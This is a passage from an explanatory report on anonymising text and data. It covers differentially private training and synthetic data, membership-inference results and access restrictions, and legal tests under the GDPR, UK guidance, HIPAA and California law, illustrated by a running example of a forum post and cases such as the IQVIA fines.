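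VaultGemma performed about as well as models trained without differential privacy five years earlier. On TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, it scored 11%, compared with 40% for the similar-sized Gemma 3 and 6% for GPT-2.

Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, found that private training also makes models state more falsehoods. They had models write encyclopedia articles and used software to check each statement against Wikipedia:

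| Model | Correct statements, AI topics | Correct statements, science topics |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 52% | 50% |
| VaultGemma | 43% | 40% |
| GPT-2 | 28% | 39% |

VaultGemma did no better than GPT-2 on the science topics, although VaultGemma's training data probably included those articles and GPT-2's couldn't have. The software's results often differed from people's judgments, but in a separate test of another model, human checkers also found more unsupported statements after differentially private training.

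The cause is partly the guarantee itself, which limits the influence of rare records whether they contain a private fact about Nora or an obscure fact about chemistry. Ramesh and colleagues trained GPT-2 on invented facts, such as the capitals of fictional countries. Without noise, the model learned facts that appeared once in each of 15 passes through the data. With ε = 30, a fact had to appear 60 times per pass, and with ε = 13 or less the model learned none of them. However, the experiment was tiny, and VaultGemma clearly learned many facts with a stricter privacy budget and far more data.

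Developers can save money by starting with an ordinary model and using private training only for the final stage, on the sensitive data. The privacy guarantee then doesn't cover anything the model memorised earlier. If the model memorised Nora's post from the original web corpus, private training on hospital records won't remove it.

### Synthetic posts and photographs

A publisher can also train a model on real posts and release new ones that the model writes. These posts can still expose real people, even though no person wrote them. If the model has memorised Nora's post, it can reproduce it with her town, job and family intact, and nothing would mark it as real.

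Synthetic text can also reveal who was in the training data, even when it doesn't copy anyone's text. In *The Canary's Echo* (Meeus, Wutschitz and colleagues, 2025), researchers planted test texts in collections of film reviews and news stories, trained a model on them without differential privacy, and had it write synthetic versions. An attacker who saw only the synthetic text could tell planted texts from similar ones left out of training, with a paired accuracy of 71% for reviews and 66% for news (guessing would give 50%).

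The researchers repeated the planted texts to make leaks easier to measure, so these figures are too high for a typical post. Publishing only the synthetic text was safer than publishing the model, because a text had to appear eight times as often in training to be equally detectable from the synthetic text. The most exposed texts began ordinarily and then became unusual, as Nora's request for a carpenter does when it turns to her grandmother's Armenian.

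If the publisher trains the generator with differential privacy, the guarantee covers all the text it generates, no matter how many posts the publisher requests. The same method works for a model that generates photographs. But if the publisher defines the guarantee per photograph, Nora's protection weakens with each picture of her in the training data, including those her friends took.

Sun and colleagues tested four ways of generating private text on nine datasets. They trained classifiers on the synthetic text and tested them on real text. The table shows the best result from the four methods for one classifier per dataset, on a scale from 0 to 100 that combines precision and recall:

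| Training data | Drug side effects (PsyTAR) | Hospital discharge summaries (MIMIC) | Cancer research (HoC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real text | 79.5 | 76.3 | 71.7 |
| Synthetic, no guarantee | 67.5 | 70.7 | 48.2 |
| Synthetic, ε = 4 | 58.0 | 64.9 | 22.9 |
| Synthetic, ε = 0.5 | 42.5 | 64.6 | 20.7 |
| Always the most common answer | 41.8 | 52.5 | 9.1 |

The amount of usefulness lost to privacy protection varies greatly. A researcher might accept the loss on the discharge summaries, but the side-effect data produced under the strictest privacy setting was hardly better than no data. No method was best in every case, so a publisher would have to try several, and choosing between them by their results on the private data can use up some of the privacy budget.

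Differential privacy also makes generated text read worse. In *Differentially-private text generation degrades output language quality*, Çano and Habernal (2025) tuned five models on three collections of text. Under stronger privacy, the models produced texts that were at least 77% shorter and 9% less grammatical, with word pairs at least 10% less varied. Private generation also needs many documents, as Krčo and colleagues point out, so it can't replace anonymisation for someone with a single letter to share.

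Sun and colleagues also tested for leaks, using the most unusual records as targets. They found signs of who was in the data even at ε = 0.5, and in a few narrow ranges the attack exceeded the mathematical limit on its success. They suggest that the generators may have been trained on some of the records before private training. That would be a real risk outside the guarantee, but it can't explain why the attack exceeded the limit, which holds regardless of what a model learned earlier. Chance or a software error is more likely, and the researchers acknowledge that their estimates in those ranges rest on few cases.

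### Restricting access to the data

A publisher can publish only summaries instead of individual records, as the US Census Bureau did with its main population tables in 2020. Summaries can still reveal facts about individuals. If a hospital reports how many of its nurses are married to women just before and just after Nora joins, the difference reveals whether she is married to a woman. The bureau therefore added noise to its tables under differential privacy, replacing an older method that swapped some households' data.

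In the backlash that Nanayakkara and Hullman describe, researchers worried about accuracy for small places and minorities, where a little noise matters more, and analysts had to learn new methods. Summaries are also useful only for questions the publisher anticipated. A table of repair requests by county would protect Nora well, but a linguist couldn't use it to study how people ask for help.

Controlled access lets approved researchers work with individual records. MIMIC, the collection of hospital records that supplied the discharge summaries in *SynBench*, requires users to obtain credentials and sign a data use agreement. Controlled access keeps more detail than the other options, which is valuable for medical research, but researchers have to wait for approval, and those who can't obtain credentials can't use the data. Three of the nine datasets in *SynBench* are restricted in some way,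 so repeating the whole study requires getting access to all three.

A publisher can also rely on a contract alone. PsyTAR, a collection of patients' posts about drug side effects, requires only a data use agreement. Such agreements commonly forbid users to re-identify people. They hinder research little, but they don't make re-identification harder, and the publisher may never learn that someone has broken the rule. The contract also doesn't cover copies obtained elsewhere, and Sun and colleagues estimate that 9.5% of PsyTAR's texts also appear in a public web corpus.

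The last option is not to release the dataset. Anyone can download Meta's recent Llama models, but Meta has not published the text used to train them. To check whether Llama had been trained on their private test data, Sun and colleagues had to search a public substitute, RedPajama, and assume it was similar. OLMo-2's training data is public, so they could search it directly, and they found about half of the cancer research examples in it. Keeping a corpus private therefore also prevents outsiders from finding out whose data it contains. If the texts came from the public web, the people in them remain exposed there.

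## When the law counts masked data as anonymous

A publisher who releases masked data has a strong legal reason to call it anonymous. The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, doesn't apply to anonymous data, so a company can keep it indefinitely, sell it or train a model on it without telling anyone. The GDPR usually still applies to pseudonymised data. A company that holds such data needs a legal ground the GDPR accepts, such as consent, must inform the people concerned, and risks a fine if it breaks these rules.

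### The EU test

Under Recital 26, part of the GDPR's preamble, whether a person is identifiable depends on "all the means reasonably likely to be used" by anyone to identify them, considering cost, time and technology. Data can count as anonymous even if some risk of identification remains. The EU's Court of Justice has held that a means doesn't count if the chance of identification is insignificant in practice. That may be because identification is impossible, would take disproportionate time, money and labour, or is against the law.

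The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national regulators, interprets this test in *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026). The board adopted the guidelines as a draft on 7 July 2026 and invited comments until 30 October, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026), so the final text may differ. Several points in the draft are bad news for publishers of masked text:

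- Identifying someone means telling them apart from others in a way that makes it possible to treat them differently. This doesn't require a name, because a unique combination of ordinary facts can be enough.
- Publishers should be wary of arguing that nobody has a motive to identify anyone. Motives change, and people also identify others by accident.
- A contract that forbids re-identification doesn't count as a legal prohibition. It can only support technical protections.
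- A technique that works on one person in a large dataset is enough to make the dataset personal data, unless the publisher handles that person's record separately.

Barth-Jones objects that a unique combination identifies nobody until someone connects it to a name. The first point makes this objection much weaker in the EU.

The draft also sets out three criteria: no record is unique, nobody can link a record to other data about the same person, and nobody can infer anything specific and meaningful about an individual. Data that meet all three are anonymous, and data that fail any of them need further analysis. Nora's masked post fails the first if no other author in the dataset shares her combination of facts, and most long forum posts would fail it too. Whether her post is anonymous then depends on whether someone could realistically trace it to her. The EDPB expects AI agents to reduce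 the time and cost of identifying people, and the results of Lermen and colleagues are already good evidence that a web search by an agent is a likely means of doing it.

Like differential privacy, the third criterion doesn't count conclusions that someone could reach without the person's own record. A bank's old loan records, for example, may show that people with certain traits often fail to repay. Applying that pattern to a new customer doesn't make the old records personal data about that customer.

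### When the answer depends on who holds the data

In September 2025 the Court of Justice ruled on a case about masked comments. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency that deals with failing banks, had collected comments from former shareholders and creditors of the Spanish bank Banco Popular and sent some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte. The SRB had replaced the names with random codes that only it could link back to people, as datenschutz-notizen explains in *Pseudonymised data not always personal according to the latest CJEU judgement*. The EU's data protection supervisor, the EDPS, objected that the SRB hadn't told the commenters it would share their comments with Deloitte.

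Jones Day's *CJEU Clarifies Scope of Personal Data in EDPS v SRB Decision* (2025) summarises the three main findings:

- A personal opinion always relates to the person who holds it.
- Pseudonymised data are not always personal data for the recipient.
- The duty to inform people applies when an organisation collects their data.

The SRB could identify the commenters at that point, so it had to tell them who would receive their comments, whether or not Deloitte could identify them.

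The same file can therefore be personal data for the sender and anonymous for the recipient. Suppose the forum's owner gives Nora's masked post to a university team. The post remains personal data for the owner, who still has her account details. For the university, the post is personal data only if the researchers, or anyone they might pass it to, could reasonably identify her.

This argument is much harder to make for a public dataset. In an earlier case, OC v Commission, the Court assessed a press release from the viewpoint of investigative journalists, because they were among its intended readers. By the same reasoning, a publisher of an open dataset has to consider everyone who can download it. The EDPB lists colleagues and neighbours among the people a publisher may need to consider, and Nora's colleagues could recognise her without a search.

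### A million Italian patients

On 23 September 2026 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, fined the Italian arm of the health data company IQVIA €7 million. IQVIA had a database on about a million patients of 800 family doctors and used it for studies commissioned by drug companies and others. It had removed the patients' names, given each patient a code, and described the data as anonymous.

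The EDPB's official summary, *Italian DPA fines IQVIA EUR 7 000 000 for unlawful processing*, lists the data that remained: year of birth, sex, location data, diagnoses, symptoms, prescriptions, examinations and vaccinations. Each patient's code stayed the same over time, linking all of these details. The Garante concluded that someone could single out patients and potentially re-identify them by reasonably available means. Years of prescriptions and diagnoses are probably as distinctive as the film ratings in the Netflix data.

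*Who Can Defend Your Anonymised Data?* (Hennis, 2026) describes IQVIA's two technical defences. IQVIA first argued that the code was a meaningless string. The Garante answered that scrambling an identifier makes it unreadable but leaves the record as unique as before. IQVIA also cited an assessment based on k-anonymity, with a final risk value of 3, which it considered low. The Garante objected that k-anonymity covers only some of the attributes, so the others can still single someone out. It also held that the data were not anonymous if IQVIA was able to re-identify patients, even if it never intended to do so.

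The masking also missed names, tax codes and addresses that doctors had typed into free-text fields, which IQVIA's extraction software didn't clean. The database therefore contained direct identifiers for about 3,370 patients, roughly one in 300, and health data for about 3,080 of them.

The SRB ruling didn't help IQVIA, because the Garante found that the company was more than a recipient of the data. Rijo (2026), in *Italy fines IQVIA €7M over health data of 1M patients*, explains that IQVIA had commissioned the add-on that copied records from the doctors' software and paid for their software subscriptions in return. The Garante held IQVIA responsible from the moment the data left each doctor's computer.

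To continue, IQVIA has 120 days either to find a proper legal basis, inform patients and meet the Garante's other conditions, or to leave the anonymisation to the doctors. The company has reserved the right to appeal, according to Quotidiano Sanità's *La replica di Iqvia* (2026).

### Facts that a text only implies

Article 9 of the GDPR bars organisations from using data that reveals ethnic origin, political opinions, religion, health or sexual orientation, among other things, unless an exception applies. Income doesn't get this extra protection, even when exposing it could harm someone.

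In case C-184/20, decided in August 2022, the Court of Justice considered whether Article 9 covers facts a reader has to deduce. A Lithuanian anti-corruption law required the heads of some publicly funded organisations to declare their private interests. An ethics commission published parts of the declarations online, including the name of each person's spouse or partner. The declarations didn't state anyone's sexual orientation, but readers could usually work it out from the two names. The Court held that this was enough for Article 9 to apply.

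Nora's "my wife" works in the same way once a photograph shows that she is a woman. If someone can identify her, a company that holds both the post and the photograph probably holds data on her sexual orientation, even though neither states it. In a 2023 case against Meta, the Court added that Article 9 applies even if the revealed information is wrong. People a model wrongly labels as gay or ill can therefore have the same protection as those it labels correctly.

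One exception covers sensitive data that a person has "manifestly made public". Nora may have done that by writing about her marriage on an open forum, but her wife and grandmother posted nothing. The exception lifts only the ban in Article 9, so a company still needs an ordinary legal basis to use the post.

### The UK's motivated intruder

The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), gives publishers a more concrete test. Its March 2025 guidance asks them to imagine a "motivated intruder" who starts out knowing nothing about the people in a dataset but wants to identify one of them. The intruder is reasonably competent, uses the internet, libraries and public records, and may question people who know more, but isn't a skilled hacker and doesn't commit burglary.

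The guidance also refers to large language models, which make the imagined intruder much more capable. A competent person with no special training can now give a masked text to an agent and have it search for the author, so a dataset that passed the test in 2020 might fail it today. The intruder in the test is a stranger, so a publisher has to consider separately what Nora's coworkers already know.

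### The American list of 18 identifiers

The United States has no general equivalent of the GDPR. HIPAA, the federal law on health records, covers most hospitals and health insurers, and their contractors. Its privacy rule gives them two ways to de-identify data.

The first, called safe harbor, requires an organisation to remove 18 types of identifier. These include names, phone numbers, record numbers, full-face photographs, all dates except the year, and places smaller than a state, although the first three digits of a ZIP code can usually stay. The organisation must also have no actual knowledge that the remaining data could identify someone.

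HIPAA wouldn't apply to a neighbourhood forum, but suppose the text of Nora's post were part of her hospital record:

| Detail | On the list? |
|---|---|
| Nora Bell | Yes |
| 207-555-0142 | Yes |
| Alder Falls | Yes |
| Children's nurse | No |
| Twelve years in the job | No, because it is a duration and not a date |
| A wife | No |
| A grandmother who speaks Armenian | No |

The list removes the town, which most training corpora leave in, and this makes re-identification much harder. Suppose Nora's state has 1.4 million residents and the same shares of nurses and people of Armenian descent as her town. About seven other people in the state would also be long-serving children's nurses of Armenian descent, and someone who could identify every match would pick Nora about 14% of the time. But if the text also shows that Nora is a woman married to a woman, and only 1 in 50 such nurses is, the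 expected number of other matches drops to 0.14 and the chance of a correct guess rises to 93%.

The final item on the list covers any other unique characteristic. That might include a combination of details like Nora's, but software can't search for one the way it searches for a phone number. The knowledge condition helps in obvious cases, such as the US health department's example of a patient whose record lists their occupation as former president of the state university. An occupation like "children's nurse" is much less likely to prompt anyone to check.

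The list works better for simple tables. Golle estimates that almost nobody has a unique combination of sex, county and year of birth, and most three-digit ZIP areas are larger than a county.

HIPAA's other route is expert determination, in which someone with suitable statistical knowledge must conclude and document that the risk of an expected recipient identifying anyone is "very small." This is much closer to the EU test, and an expert could catch Nora's combination of facts. But the rule doesn't put a number on "very small," so the outcome depends heavily on which expert the hospital hires and which attacks that expert considers.

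### Public posts in California

California's consumer privacy law, which applies to larger businesses, excludes publicly available information, including anything a business reasonably believes a person has lawfully made available to the general public. A company that copied Nora's post from an open forum could therefore argue that the law doesn't cover even the unmasked version, with her name and phone number. It could make the same argument about many of the résumés that Hong and colleagues found in CommonPool. The GDPR has no such general exclusion, so a public post about an identifiable person is still personal data in the EU.

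The law counts what a company infers from the post as personal information when the company uses it to build a profile of someone. In 2022 California's attorney general concluded that people can ask to see such inferences even if they came from public sources. Nora might therefore have a right to see that a company had labelled her a lesbian of Armenian descent, but not to see the copy of her post that it used.

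### Protecting people or blocking research

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing the GDPR's definition of personal data as part of its Digital Omnibus package. Under the proposal, information wouldn't be personal data for one organisation merely because another could identify the person. The Commission said this reflected the SRB ruling. The EDPB and the EDPS criticised the new definition (Kaufmann, 2026, *EDPB and EDPS release much-anticipated joint opinion on the EU Digital Omnibus*).

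National governments, which negotiate in the Council of the EU, haven't been keen on the change either. A Council draft dated 20 February 2026 removed it, according to IAPP's *EU member states' leaked Digital Omnibus compromise proposal eliminates revised GDPR definition* (2026). In the Council's *Digital omnibus on GDPR/P2B* (2026), a collection of governments' comments, France and Poland welcomed the removal. Marina Kaljurand, who is drafting the European Parliament's position, also wanted to keep the existing definition, Tar reported on 1 July in *EU digital reform shouldn't amend personal data definition, says key lawmaker* (2026). Governments had not yet agreed on the whole package. The current definition, as the Court interpreted it in the SRB case, applies unless the Parliament and the Council both adopt a change.

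Supporters of the reform think regulators read the law too broadly. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) complains that regulators have turned the GDPR into a "law of everything". A strict reading can hinder research. In 2023 the Garante ruled against THIN, another database of family doctors' records. Trevisan & Cuonzo (2023), in *Did I Really Anonymize That Data?*, note that institutions use THIN to study epidemics, patient care and the approval of medicines. Italian doctors also stopped sending records to IQVIA that year, and Rijo reports that researchers have used its database less since.

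Digital-rights groups take the other side. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomes the Council's decision to leave the definition unchanged. A narrower definition could encourage companies to split their work so that one firm keeps the names while another analyses the records and claims they are anonymous. The people in the records would then have no rights against the second firm, even if a leak or a better search tool later exposed them.

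Classifying data as personal doesn't ban research. France's regulator, CNIL, had authorised IQVIA to run two health databases there, one of them supplied by about 14,000 pharmacies. CNIL fined the company €5 million in May 2026, in particular for not following safeguards meant to limit the risks to patients, according to its *Health data* (2026). The GDPR also relaxes the duty to inform people when researchers got the data from someone else and contacting everyone would take disproportionate effort.

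A better argument for the reform is that publishers have less reason to pay for anything beyond basic masking if almost no detailed data can qualify as anonymous. The EDPB offers a partial answer. Promptly anonymising the data and deleting the originals can help a company justify having used the personal data in the first place, though this is a much weaker incentive than having the data fall outside the law altogether.

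The strict test is easiest to defend for open datasets because, as AOL's search logs showed, a publisher can't recall the copies when better tools appear. It is harder to defend for coded records that a hospital lets a few researchers use on a secure system, if the researchers have no realistic way to identify the patients. The SRB ruling allows those records to count as anonymous for the researchers under the existing definition.
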